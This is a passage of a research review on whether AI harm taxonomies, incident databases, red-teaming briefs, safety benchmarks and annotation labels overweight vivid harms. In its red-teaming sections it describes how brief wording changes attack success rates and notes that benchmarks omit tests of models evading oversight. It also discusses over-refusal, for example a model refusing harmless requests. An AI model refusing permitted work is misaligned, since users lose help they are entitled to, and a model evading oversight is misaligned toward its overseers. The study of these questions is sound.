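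Malicious use got the most coverage in four of the six countries. Socioeconomic and environmental harms got the most in South Africa and the United States, and American outlets supplied nearly two-thirds of the articles. Human-computer interaction, the domain for unsafe reliance on AI and loss of human control over decisions, got the least coverage in all six countries and accounted for 9.3% of all articles.

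A harm's rank in a count like this depends partly on which other harms are grouped with it. Rising inequality, an undramatic harm, belongs to one of the two most heavily covered domains, which seems to conflict with the idea that news favours dramatic harms. But that domain is broad, since it includes economic, cultural and environmental effects. In the 27-country study, where environmental risks had their own category, they came last.

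Outlets can also report different harms under the same heading. Allaham and colleagues compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9% of those from left-wing ones. The right-wing outlets wrote about chatbots trained to favour the left and a Google image generator that portrayed the founding fathers as people of colour. The left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour and a pregnant woman arrested after a false facial-recognition match. A developer who saw only the percentages might conclude that both sides wanted the same problems fixed.

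Right-wing outlets gave malicious use the most attention, at 43.1% of their articles, while only 25.7% covered socioeconomic and environmental harms. Centre-right outlets covered socioeconomic and environmental harms in 40.2% of their articles, more than any other group, so the difference in coverage is not a simple split between left and right. Only about 460 of the articles came from right-wing outlets.

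The researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and dead links. Nine of their forty search terms came from articles in the AI Incident Database, which may have slightly biased the sample towards harms already in the database. Neither study had base rates, so unlike the studies of causes of death, they can't show whether the coverage was out of proportion to the harm.

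### The 499 incidents

Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University picked out 499 incidents involving generative AI from the AI Incident Database and a similar repository called AIAAIC. They read each one and recorded up to two harms, who suffered them, and what had gone wrong.

Impersonation or identity theft was the most common harm, with 108 incidents, followed by political manipulation with 95 and loss of copyright or control over one's likeness with 69. Bodily injury had only two incidents, and over-reliance, job loss and excessive energy consumption had one each. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, often through deepfakes. Hallucination, in which a system presents something false as fact, contributed to 56.

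Li and colleagues warn that their data probably don't represent the scope or frequency of real harms, so the two injuries and one case of overreliance they recorded are probably not the true totals. They suspect that the press overreports sensational or easily understood harms, such as deepfake impersonation, and underreports faults in how companies collect data or build safeguards. People who secretly use a chatbot at work also have good reason to avoid press coverage. Hoffmann similarly thinks the AI Incident Database overrepresents deliberate misuse compared with "integration harm", the unintended damage that comes from deploying a system in a particular setting.

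Harms are probably also more likely to be catalogued when someone checks the system's output. All but one of the incidents in which hallucination harmed someone's civil liberties involved false information presented in court, where opposing lawyers look up citations and judges criticize false ones publicly. A patient who gets a wrong dose from a chatbot may have no one to check it, and may feel unwell without knowing why.

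The definition of an incident excludes some gradual harms. AIAAIC requires a sudden event, and the AI Incident Database also counts single events. If a student slowly lost the ability to write without help, neither database would include the harm, even if journalists covered it well.

Some of the tilt towards serious harm comes from how the researchers coded incidents, not from press coverage. When an incident had more than two harms, they kept the two most severe. When a report didn't say whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst case. For example, one user had a dog put down on a chatbot's advice, and the researchers coded the incident as though the advice had been wrong. These rules are sensible for a study of risk, but they make the counts a worse guide to typical outcomes.

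### What such counts show about how common a harm is

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = events × share that someone notices × share of those that the press covers

The table applies this to two harms, using invented figures.

| Harm | Events a year | Share noticed | Share of those covered | Reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong dose | 5,000 | 1% | 2% | 1 |
| Fraud with a cloned voice | 100 | 90% | 50% | 45 |

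Wrong doses are fifty times as common as the frauds, but a database would contain 45 times as many frauds as wrong doses. Working out the number of events from the number of reports requires the figures in the other two columns, which nobody knows for most AI harms.

Trends within one category are a little more reliable than comparisons between categories, but only if the share of incidents that get reported stays constant. Booth reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 passed the total for 2024. Atherton attributes part of this rise to closer media scrutiny. More people were also using AI, so the number of incidents per user could have fallen while the total rose.

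The OECD tries to adjust for growing attention to AI by dividing the number of incidents and hazards by the number of AI-related news events. At a conference in January 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that the count was rising but this share was stable. By December, it reported on the monitor's front page that the share had fallen. This correction is useful for studying the news, but it can't give a base rate of harm, because a wave of articles about AI companies' stock prices would lower the share even if AI caused just as much harm as before.

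The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups the monitor's reports into 14 clusters by themes such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. The share of coverage has increased in some clusters, fluctuated in others and declined in the rest.

Because these are shares, a theme can decline even if the number of reports about it doesn't fall. If privacy and deepfakes each get 100 reports a month, and deepfakes then rise to 300, privacy's share drops from half to a quarter. Coverage would be intermittent if attention came in bursts after striking events, but some harms also come in bursts. For example, a new trick for fooling voice-recognition software could cause fifty frauds in a month and none after banks block it.

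Booth also describes a tool that sorts the AI Incident Database by type of harm. Reports of malicious use rose eightfold after 2022, while reports of misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. AI systems probably didn't produce less misinformation that year, since many more people were using them. Journalists may have started to find misinformation less newsworthy.

Reports about human-computer interaction rose in 2025, partly because of cases in which chatbots seemed to reinforce users' delusions. This domain had received the least news coverage in the six-country study, which ended in October 2024. A developer guided by that coverage would have given these harms the lowest priority just before they became a major story.

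Incident counts are much better at showing that a harm can happen, and how. Voice-cloning fraud, for instance, is no longer hypothetical. Li and colleagues also found that most of the incidents harmed people who weren't using the AI system, such as the subject of a fake video. A developer who surveyed only its own users would have missed these people. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most victims were using the system. Li and colleagues think generative AI is different in this respect, though the earlier team also had language models code the incidents.

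Compulsory reporting will fill only some of the gaps. The EU's AI Act and a Californian law require developers to report incidents to the authorities, but according to Booth, only the most serious ones qualify. Official records may therefore cover disasters fairly completely long before they include less serious incidents such as wrong doses.

### How a list affects the people who use it

A list can distort people's judgement even if nobody who uses it has read the news. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), three of the psychologists behind the study of causes of death, showed this in *Fault Trees*. A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to sort everything that could go wrong with a machine into branches. Participants judged how likely each branch of a tree was to contain the reason a car fails to start. The trees had between four and eight branches.

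Suppose a tree has no branch for the ignition. Ignition faults still stop cars, so a careful reader should add their probability to the branch for "all other problems". Participants mostly failed to do this. They gave much of the missing branches' probability to the remaining branches, and seemed hardly to notice that anything was missing. Adding detail to the tree had only small effects, but people judged a branch more important when the researchers split it into two.

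People may neglect a missing branch because they don't think of the causes it contained, because they are unsure where those causes belong, or because they trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They concluded that failing to think of causes, a form of the availability heuristic, was a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that uncertainty about where causes belong made the problem worse.

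Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers a general account of the effect of splitting. In this theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, *s*, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that description A is true rather than description B is:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

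The important assumption is that a more detailed description usually gets more support. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" covers exactly the same deaths as "accidental death", but people tend to judge it more likely because the details remind them of cases they would have overlooked. Describing the alternative in more detail makes the original description seem less likely. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed both predictions, though the effect was weaker when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities.

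Suppose the chatbot team has a taxonomy with five headings, and each member divides 100 points among them according to how likely each heading is to produce the next serious complaint. The first column of the table shows one member's answers. In the second, the taxonomy omits "inaccurate information", and in the third, it splits that heading into wrong doses, false legal advice and invented news. The figures are made up, and the experiments support only the direction of the changes.

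| Heading | Original list | One heading deleted | One heading split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons | 30 | 37 | 25 |
| Hacking | 25 | 31 | 21 |
| Hate speech | 15 | 18 | 13 |
| Inaccurate information | 20 | | 33 |
| Other | 10 | 14 | 8 |

After the deletion, "other" should rise from 10 to 30, since it now covers everything that was under "inaccurate information". It rises only to 14, and weapons seem more likely than before although nothing about weapons has changed. The third column is calculated from the formula. If each heading's support equals its original points, and the three new headings have support of 15, 13 and 12, inaccurate information has 40 out of 120, or 33%. It now ranks above weapons, although the team has again learned nothing new.

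Splitting a harm into parts helps readers think of it only if the parts have recognisable names. In the MIT taxonomy, a wrong dose from a chatbot could come under misinformation, AI system failures or, if the patient trusted the chatbot too much, human-computer interaction. Someone reading the seven headings might not think of wrong doses.

News coverage could therefore also influence people through the taxonomies they use. If a harm gets a lot of coverage, taxonomy writers may know more about its varieties and give it more subheadings, such as one each for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. People who use the taxonomy would then overrate that harm even if they had never seen the coverage. No one seems to have tested this with a real AI taxonomy.

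### The case for expert taxonomies

The best defence of the taxonomies is that their writers often start from research or policy rather than headlines. Li and colleagues compared 499 reported incidents with earlier taxonomies and found only one harm missing from the literature they had reviewed, which was the flooding of places meant for human work with AI-generated material. For example, several magazines got so many machine-written stories that they stopped taking submissions online. The earlier taxonomies also listed some harms that none of the 499 incidents involved.

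The 27-country study is further evidence that catalogues of AI harms don't simply copy the news. Allaham and co-authors found 16 categories of risk in the news that were missing from the AIR taxonomy, which its writers had based on government and company policies. A taxonomy copied from the news would presumably have included most of them. The result also suggests that news coverage can broaden a taxonomy as well as distort it.

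Experts also have good reason to list harms that haven't happened. A taxonomy of reported incidents could not have included voice-cloning fraud until someone had lost money to it.

But a taxonomy can mention every harm and still list vivid ones first, with the most subheadings and the longest examples. Its writers also read the news, and some of the research they review is based on reported incidents. When experts try to imagine unprecedented harms, they may also favour the scenarios that come to mind most easily. Allaham and colleagues chose the MIT taxonomy partly because earlier research had found signs of selection bias in lists made by single groups of experts. Merging 56 lists should cancel out the biases particular to each one, but not a bias that most of them share.

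To settle this, researchers could take a few dozen AI harms and measure how much news coverage each got before a taxonomy came out, how often it happened, and how severe it was according to people who hadn't seen the other two figures. They could then test whether coverage predicted the number of subheadings and examples each harm got in the taxonomy, after allowing for frequency and severity. The defence would be right if it didn't, but if it did, literature reviews would be passing on the bias of the news and making it look more respectable.

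Researchers could also compare successive editions of the same taxonomy. They could check whether a category expanded after a burst of news coverage, and whether categories for harms that had become just as common without the publicity expanded too. The EU's decision to ban AI-generated sexual imagery after the Grok scandal fits the idea that publicity expands these lists, but it is a single case with no comparison.

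The taxonomies and news archives already exist, so the hard part is finding out how often each harm occurs. To estimate how often chatbots give wrong doses, pharmacists could check a random sample of real conversations in which people asked about medicines. This would be slow and would raise privacy problems, but it would count errors that neither patients nor journalists had noticed.

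## Do red teams and safety test sets favour vivid harms?

Red teams and safety test writers pay more attention to some harms than to others, but vividness only partly explains which ones. Older test sets, for example, contain about three times as many questions about fraud as about self-harm, although most people would find self-harm more distressing to picture. No one seems to have measured whether testers choose harms because those harms come easily to mind.

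The evidence consists mainly of interviews, counts of test questions and one large simulation, nearly all published since 2024. It is much weaker than the evidence on how people judge causes of death. Most of it describes what the tests contain, which is only a rough guide to what the people who wrote them were thinking.

### How an exercise gets its scope

Red teams work from written briefs, which vary widely in how much they leave open. According to Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, the AI company Anthropic once told several hundred untrained crowdworkers simply to "make the AI behave badly", which left them to think of harms themselves. Other briefs name one area, such as medicine or cybersecurity, and list its subcategories, so whoever wrote the brief has already made most of the choices.

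The choice of testers matters too. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI consulted more than fifty outside experts, most of whom worked in cybersecurity or in moderating online content. OpenAI said it began with a hypothesis about which areas were riskiest and adjusted it during testing. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, argue that engineers tend to find some harms obvious and overlook others, and that user complaints and critical press coverage have fuelled red-teaming. If so, news coverage affects what gets tested. But their essay is informed commentary and contains no quantitative evidence.

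The team also has to decide what counts as success. Many teams report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful answer out of the system. This measure suits harms that begin with a suspicious request. If a tester asks for help with a weapon, the chatbot should refuse, and a refusal is easy to recognise. But if a father asks how much of a medicine to give his child, the chatbot shouldn't necessarily refuse, so a red team that only counts refusals will miss wrong doses, even if its members are worried about them.

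### What people who build test sets say

In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. They searched public repositories for such datasets and invited 76 of the people behind them. Fifteen of the 22 interviewed were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews provide little evidence about how large AI companies choose what to test.

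In their review of earlier work, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues write that red-teaming tends to reflect harms that are easy to measure, matter for regulatory compliance or have caused a public controversy. This is a judgement about the literature rather than a finding from their interviews, though the interviews contain examples of each influence. One man became interested in red-teaming after he saw Reddit users sharing ChatGPT's detailed answers about robbery. Another participant wanted to check models against the EU AI Act's requirements. A third entered a red-teaming competition and later expanded the work into a research project.

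The Reddit case is probably the study's closest match to the availability heuristic, since a striking example drew someone to the subject. But it doesn't show that he overestimated how often chatbots help robbers, and the researchers didn't ask participants to estimate how common any harm was.

One participant explained why most of his data concerned illegal suggestions: "I think this is most important and most straightforward." He added that fake news about celebrities was less severe. He cited severity and ease, but not how often these harms occur.

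Ten of the 22 participants reused other people's datasets, usually along with their categories of harm. Some had few datasets to choose from when they started, and others wanted results they could compare with earlier papers. Two took prompts from AdvBench, a popular set of about 500. The harms in AdvBench may have been chosen quickly, but other people are still testing for them years later.

Reuse can also make a set of harms look complete. One participant considered his dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a published taxonomy. People made the same mistake with fault trees, hardly noticing when a branch was missing. Experts from outside computer science might help, but none of the 22 participants had worked with any on red-teaming. One said that judging instructions for making poison gas would take a professional.

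Even teams that collected harms from scratch filtered them. One team building a dataset about social stigmas asked people for examples and read papers, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. A stigma common in rural India but unfamiliar to Americans would probably have been left out.

### How the wording of a brief changes the results

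In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. They identified thirteen ways the instructions and set-up varied. For example, instructions differed in length, in how specifically they named a risk, and in whether they defined harm or gave examples. Testers differed in expertise and in how much time they had, which ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Two teams testing the same chatbot for the same kind of harm could therefore be running almost entirely different tests.

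The researchers then ran an experiment with AI agents as testers. They took five real briefs that organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for human testers. A language model rewrote each brief for three kinds of harm (loss of autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The least detailed versions named only the general kind of harm, the next level added a subtype, such as loss of life, and the most detailed also added one specific harm. One agent wrote 100 test prompts for each version and tried them on five AI models, which gave 20,812 usable results. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

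The table shows the percentage of attempts that got a harmful answer.

| Kind of harm | General | Subtype | One specific harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | 19.2 | 18.9 | 15.3 |
| Physical | 14.6 | 13.1 | 12.5 |
| Psychological | 20.7 | 16.0 | 22.7 |
| All three | 18.3 | 16.1 | 17.3 |

Overall, the most general and the most specific briefs both worked better than those in between. However, more detail made testing less productive for autonomy and physical harm, while for psychological harm the most detailed briefs were the most productive.

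The specific briefs about physical harm named a vivid danger, the manufacture of a poison. On the largest of the five models, these briefs succeeded in 5.3% of attempts, compared with 13.9% for general briefs about physical harm. Feffer and colleagues think naming the poison triggered the model's safeguards. If developers have already trained a model to refuse the most frightening requests, a team that tests only for those will get a reassuring result, even though the model still gives harmful answers to less obvious requests.

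Briefs with examples succeeded in 21.7% of attempts, compared with 14.4% for briefs without them. Briefs that defined harm succeeded less often than those that didn't (15.1% compared with 18.7%). This may be because examples give the agent something to imitate, while definitions prompt it to refuse. But the researchers compared briefs that already had examples or definitions with briefs that didn't, rather than adding or removing them. There were only five original briefs, so other differences among those five could explain both results.

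The harm named in the brief affected the odds of success almost as much as the model tested. Changing the harm typically shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the model by about 1.31. These figures are rough because they come from three kinds of harm and five models. Still, they support the researchers' point that a brief limits what an exercise can find, so a team that finds few harms of some kind may have written a poor brief for that kind.

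This supports the case about availability only indirectly. Feffer and colleagues varied the wording of the briefs, not the salience of the harms, and their testers were AI agents with no exposure to that day's news. Each brief also named the harm, so the agents didn't have to think of one. The results show that small choices by the writer of a brief can change what a red team finds, but not that those choices follow the news.

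An experiment with human testers could test this more directly. Researchers could give all the testers the same open brief, but with a chemical attack as the example for half of them and a wrong dose of medicine for the other half, then count the topics each group tried. If the testers who read about the attack mostly tried weapons and explosives, the example would have narrowed their search. Researchers could also test the effect of news by running the open brief again in the week after a widely reported AI scandal.

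### What the test sets contain

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring method. Researchers can count the questions about each harm, which is a more objective measure of how much attention each harm gets than interviews are.

In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) drew up 44 categories of harmful request and had GPT-4 sort the questions from ten safety datasets then in use into them. Fraud, hacking, sexual content and social stereotypes were heavily over-represented. Self-harm had about a third as many questions as the biggest categories, and violations of privacy and crimes involving animals were also rare. Only a few datasets covered legal advice or political campaigning.

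Vividness explains this pattern poorly. Sexual content is vivid, but so are self-harm and cruelty to animals. Fraud usually involves forms, bank transfers and misleading emails. Privacy violations fit the explanation better, since they are undramatic and the datasets neglected them.

Xie and colleagues say the datasets favoured categories that people perceive as more prevalent. If that's right, the datasets' writers were trying to cover the most common harms, and they may have succeeded, since fraud is probably one of the more common things people try to do with a chatbot. But the researchers had no base rates, so nobody can tell whether the writers judged prevalence correctly.

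A harm's rank in these counts depends on how broad its category is, as it does in the counts of news articles. Many questions are also near-duplicates, so a category may be large because its questions are easy to reword. One of the people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed complained that most of the harmful actions in BeaverTails, another popular dataset, were rewordings of the same few.

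Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, grouped the questions in five newer benchmarks by meaning rather than sorting them into fixed categories. They converted each question into numbers that represent its meaning, used software to group similar questions, and had a language model label the groups. The six groups had labels such as hate, self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy and criminal planning. The benchmarks emphasised different harms. WildGuardMix had many questions about self-harm, while a dataset from the company Gretel concentrated on privacy.

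Self-harm was therefore neglected in the older datasets but prominent in at least one newer one, which is a reason not to generalise about safety tests from a single count. The emphasis on privacy is also easy to explain without psychology, because Gretel's dataset was about generating artificial data that protects people's privacy. The groups are fairly rough, since they overlapped and the researchers used 85% confidence instead of the usual 95% to include smaller benchmarks.

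The largest review, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), examined 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 tested only for risks their writers had defined in advance, while just two looked for unforeseen failures. Tests for predefined risks depend on somebody having thought of the harm, so they are vulnerable to whatever limits people's imagination, whether vividness, professional training or an old taxonomy.

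Vividness may influence how writers phrase questions more than which topics they choose. According to *Intent Laundering* (2026), two of the most popular test sets contain far more openly alarming language than real misuse does.

### Too much catastrophe or too much offensive text?

Critics disagree about which harms get too much attention. Some say that safety testing focuses too much on speculative catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted plague, while people suffer more ordinary harms. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that because red-teaming comes from military war games and cybersecurity, testers usually imagine a hostile attacker and pay less attention to problems like racial stereotypes or poor treatment of people who speak a minority dialect.

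Others think testers spend too much time making chatbots say rude things. Gillespie and colleagues point out that the usual list of harms closely resembles the one social media companies use to moderate posts, with hate speech, harassment, sexual content and graphic violence on both. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) object more broadly that testers look for flaws in a model and neglect what happens when people and organisations use it. A chatbot might pass every test and still do damage because a hospital relies on it for a task it can't do.

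The best figures on this dispute come from *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to compare 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks with the list of dangerous abilities and tendencies in the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. Among the questions relevant to the list, an average of 61.6% tested for hallucination and 31.2% for unreliable performance. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop other AI systems on its own.

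The six benchmarks covered undramatic harms such as hallucination and unreliability but none of the most frightening scenarios. This is only weak evidence against the idea that testers favour dramatic harms, because the benchmarks were mostly general exams. More than half the questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects like law and chemistry, which was written to measure knowledge rather than to guard against particular harms. The six benchmarks also left out specialised tests of dangerous abilities, including one on biology that both OpenAI and Anthropic had used.

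Both complaints can be right, but about different tests. The datasets that Xie and colleagues counted contain plenty of sexual content and stereotypes, but would disappoint someone worried about an AI system escaping human control, just as a specialised test for biological weapons would disappoint someone worried about stereotypes. Neither would catch a model that gives the wrong dose of a medicine. A general exam might include a medical question, but a model that picks the right answer from four options could still mislead a parent who forgets to mention their child's weight.

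### Test sets compared with real use

One way to find out whether a test set is skewed is to compare it with what people really ask. Yu and colleagues did this on a small scale, using WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They multiplied the share of test questions that a model failed to refuse by how common such requests are:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

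Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, so it looks almost equally safe on both. But in a million real requests, about 500 would concern self-harm and 1,400 would involve hate. If the model refused real requests at the same rates, it would answer about 11 of the first kind and 69 of the second. (Yu and colleagues also give figures for violence and sexual content, but they seem to have swapped the two shares in the calculation.)

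A developer might still be right to work on self-harm before hate, because the formula leaves out severity, and one bad answer to a suicidal teenager could easily do more damage than six hateful jokes. The formula also assumes that test questions resemble real ones, which is doubtful if test writers use more alarming language than real users do. And it counts only requests that look harmful, so it would leave out the father asking about his child's medicine.

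Many developers and researchers give every category of harm equal space in their tests, which avoids the question of how frequent each harm is. Xie and colleagues did this in their own benchmark, which has ten questions for each of its 44 categories. The developers of the Beam model used 100 conversations for each category, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). This prevents a vivid harm from dominating the test, as long as the list of categories is sensible. But a test with equal numbers of questions about fraud and animal cruelty isn't representative unless people ask about them equally often. If a developer averages the results into one score, animal cruelty counts for as much as fraud.

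Even researchers who use real conversations sometimes discard information about how common each harm is. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, built a set of 200 harmful requests, 68 of them from real chats, and capped the number in each category so that common harms wouldn't dominate. The cap was reasonable for a study of how chatbots phrase refusals, which needed examples of every kind, but a study of which harms are common would have to omit it.

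Beam's developers also tested harmless requests, which many safety tests omit. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests but complied with only 81.5% of harmless ones. A team that looked only at the first figure might keep making the model stricter without noticing how many harmless requests it was turning away.

The most relevant evidence on undramatic harms comes from medicine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, in which models that had done well on benchmarks still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. This fits the worry about wrong doses, but it doesn't show whether testers missed these failures because they were undramatic or because exam questions are a poor substitute for patients.

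Another approach is to compare tests with reported incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and AI. It concludes that tests of a model on its own can't anticipate the most common ways children come to harm in these reports. Some of the suggested remedies, such as checking users' ages and getting consent before depicting a real person, have little to do with how a model answers a question. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, also notes concerns that taxonomies based on theory or regulation may miss failures seen in practice, and discusses building tests from incidents instead.

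Tests based on incidents would be more realistic, but they could also be skewed towards harms that journalists report, as incident databases are. If the mix of harms in a test set differs from the mix in an incident database, either could be out of proportion.

Automated red-teaming won't help with harms that nobody listed, although recent studies show that it finds more failures than human testers do, and at lower cost. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, points out that these comparisons use a set of harms that developers fixed beforehand, so any tester who stays within that set will miss whatever the developers left out. He found that English benchmarks had missed harmful answers that a current model gave to prompts in other languages. He wants testers who live and work in different settings from the developers. A nurse in Bengaluru may think of failures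 that wouldn't occur to an engineer in San Francisco, even if both are relying on memory.

### Explanations other than vividness

Ease of scoring probably explains much of why safety tests contain so many questions about crimes and so few about subtly bad advice. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail results, which suit requests that a chatbot should plainly refuse. But a refusal to discuss methods of self-harm is as easy to score as a refusal to help with fraud, so ease of scoring can't explain why the older datasets had so much less on self-harm. Some writers may have found the subject too upsetting to write dozens of questions about. If so, vividness would have reduced the amount of testing, the opposite of what we would expect from the availability heuristic.

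Legal risk explains some choices that vividness can't. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues removed 100 questions about copyright from HarmBench, a widely used test set, because he disagreed with how its creators had labelled them. Few people worry much about AI systems reproducing song lyrics, but copyright holders can sue. The law may affect future tests more than past ones, since most of the tests that Prandi and colleagues examined are older than the EU's rules.

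Concern for reputation is harder to separate from availability. A company may test its chatbot for racist jokes because a screenshot of one would quickly make the news, while harm from wrong dosage advice would probably never be traced to the chatbot. The company's managers may know that racist jokes are rare and still want to avoid the headlines. News coverage would then determine what the company tests, much as the distortion view predicts, but teaching the managers about base rates wouldn't change their minds. The company would need a different incentive, such as a regulator that asks about harms that don't make the news, to pay more attention to them.

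That leaves severity, which would justify testing for some rare harms first. It's hard to check whether test writers considered it, because only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the distinction.

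## Do annotators' safety labels favour vivid harms?

Annotators probably flag vivid harms more readily than undramatic ones, sometimes even when the content is harmless, but no one seems to have measured this properly. Researchers would need a set of vivid and undramatic items that experts had already checked, so they could count how often annotators were wrong about each kind. The evidence comes from annotators' comments, a comparison of lay and expert raters, a few small experiments and the behaviour of finished models. It is recent and much weaker than the evidence on causes of death.

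An annotator decides whether one item is harmful, not how often such harms occur. Availability could still affect the label, because an answer may seem more harmful to someone who can easily recall or imagine a case in which such an answer hurt somebody.

### From guideline to trained model

Annotators usually work from a written guideline that defines each kind of harm and may give examples. They answer a fixed set of questions about one item at a time. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate how harmful AI-generated images were on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "completely", and then to say why each image might be harmful. The form listed violence, sexual content and stereotypes as possible reasons, with a box for anything else.

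Annotation guidelines can favour vivid harms through their choice of examples. If all the examples of dangerous advice are about bombs, an annotator in a hurry may label advice that gives the wrong dose of a medicine as safe, because it doesn't look much like the examples.

A severity scale can have a similar effect. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 265,000 questions and answers, which annotators and an AI system labelled together using 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. The highest level is for serious and widespread harm, often to groups, while severe harm to one person generally counts as moderate. An answer that kills one patient would therefore probably be "moderate", even if a chatbot gives it to thousands of people, because annotators rate one answer at a time.

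Developers can use the labels to train a classifier, a program that predicts whether an annotator would call something harmful. The classifier that Ji and colleagues trained agreed with the labels 93% of the time. This score measures only agreement, so a classifier that reproduced every label, including the mistaken ones, would score 100%.

Developers can also train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, R. Annotators compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Training then adjusts the scores so that this formula predicts their choices as well as possible:

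P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If two answers have the same score, the formula gives each a 50% chance that the annotator will choose it. If one answer scores two points higher, its chance is 88%. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Ji and colleagues used separate scores for helpfulness and harmfulness, so that a helpful answer could still count as harmful. If annotators nearly always prefer a refusal when a question mentions explosives, the chatbot will learn to refuse such questions, including harmless ones.

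### How labelling errors can create a false difference

Suppose the chatbot team asks annotators to check 1,000 answers about explosives and 1,000 about medicines, and 100 answers in each set are harmful. The annotators catch 95% of the harmful answers about explosives, but they also flag 20% of the harmless ones, such as an explanation of how fireworks get their colours. They catch only 60% of the harmful answers about medicines and flag 5% of the harmless ones.

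| | Explosives | Medicines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answers flagged | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 180 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| All answers flagged | 275 (27.5%) | 105 (10.5%) |

A model trained on these labels would learn that answers about explosives are harmful more than twice as often as answers about medicines, although the true rate is 10% for both. The annotators flag 170 more answers about explosives than about medicines, and 135 of those extra flags are false alarms.

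The 10.5% figure for medicines is very close to the true rate only because 45 false alarms roughly offset 40 missed errors. A team that compared the total with a base rate would not detect these mistakes, so it would also need an expert to check individual answers.

Asking more people wouldn't necessarily help. Three annotators who made their mistakes independently would, by majority vote, flag 193 answers about explosives and 71 about medicines. They would raise fewer false alarms, but explosives would still seem 2.7 times as dangerous as medicines. Real annotators probably share many of their mistakes, so voting would correct fewer mistakes than in this example.

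### What annotators see in images

Wang and colleagues recruited 637 annotators of different ethnicities, ages and genders to rate 1,000 images, each shown with the prompt that produced it. Annotators often flagged bias and sexual content even though the prompts barely mentioned either. The researchers took this as evidence that people are good at inferring subtle harms.

It is weaker evidence that people see vivid harms where there are none. The prompts came from a dataset designed to get harmful pictures out of image generators, so an innocent prompt could easily produce a sexual image. For example, "A secretary sitting on the table" produced an image that 19 annotators marked as sexual and 18 marked as a stereotype. The form also listed both harms, which would have reminded annotators to look for them. Stereotypes are a fairly undramatic harm, but annotators often marked them, which suggests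 that listing a harm on the form can lead people to report it even when it isn't vivid.

Another image looks more like a false alarm. Its prompt was "Red paint over man sleeping". Annotators could read the prompt, but 28 marked the image as violent and only four as not harmful. Several commented that people might take the paint for blood. If the label is supposed to record what the image depicts, the 28 were wrong. But the form asked why the image *might* be harmful, and someone who saw it without the prompt could well be upset.

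The comments also suggested that nudity tended to outweigh other harms, such as stereotypes and violence. Wang and colleagues thought this was probably because nudity is easier to identify, while stereotyping is a matter of degree. They also thought annotators may have failed to record some harms because others were more salient. Vividness alone can't explain the pattern, because violence is vivid too.

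Annotators mentioned fear more than any other emotion, in 233 comments. Nearly half of these were about violent images, but the next largest group was about images that annotators had marked as not harmful, so some people can evidently find an image frightening without calling it harmful. The comments may not be typical of annotators' reactions, though, since annotators commented on only about 17% of the images they rated, and a third of them left no comments.

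### Harms that users don't notice

A chatbot can do harm without saying anything alarming. Suppose a woman writes that her sister hasn't called for a week and must be punishing her. If the chatbot warmly agrees, she may feel better briefly but end up angrier with her sister.

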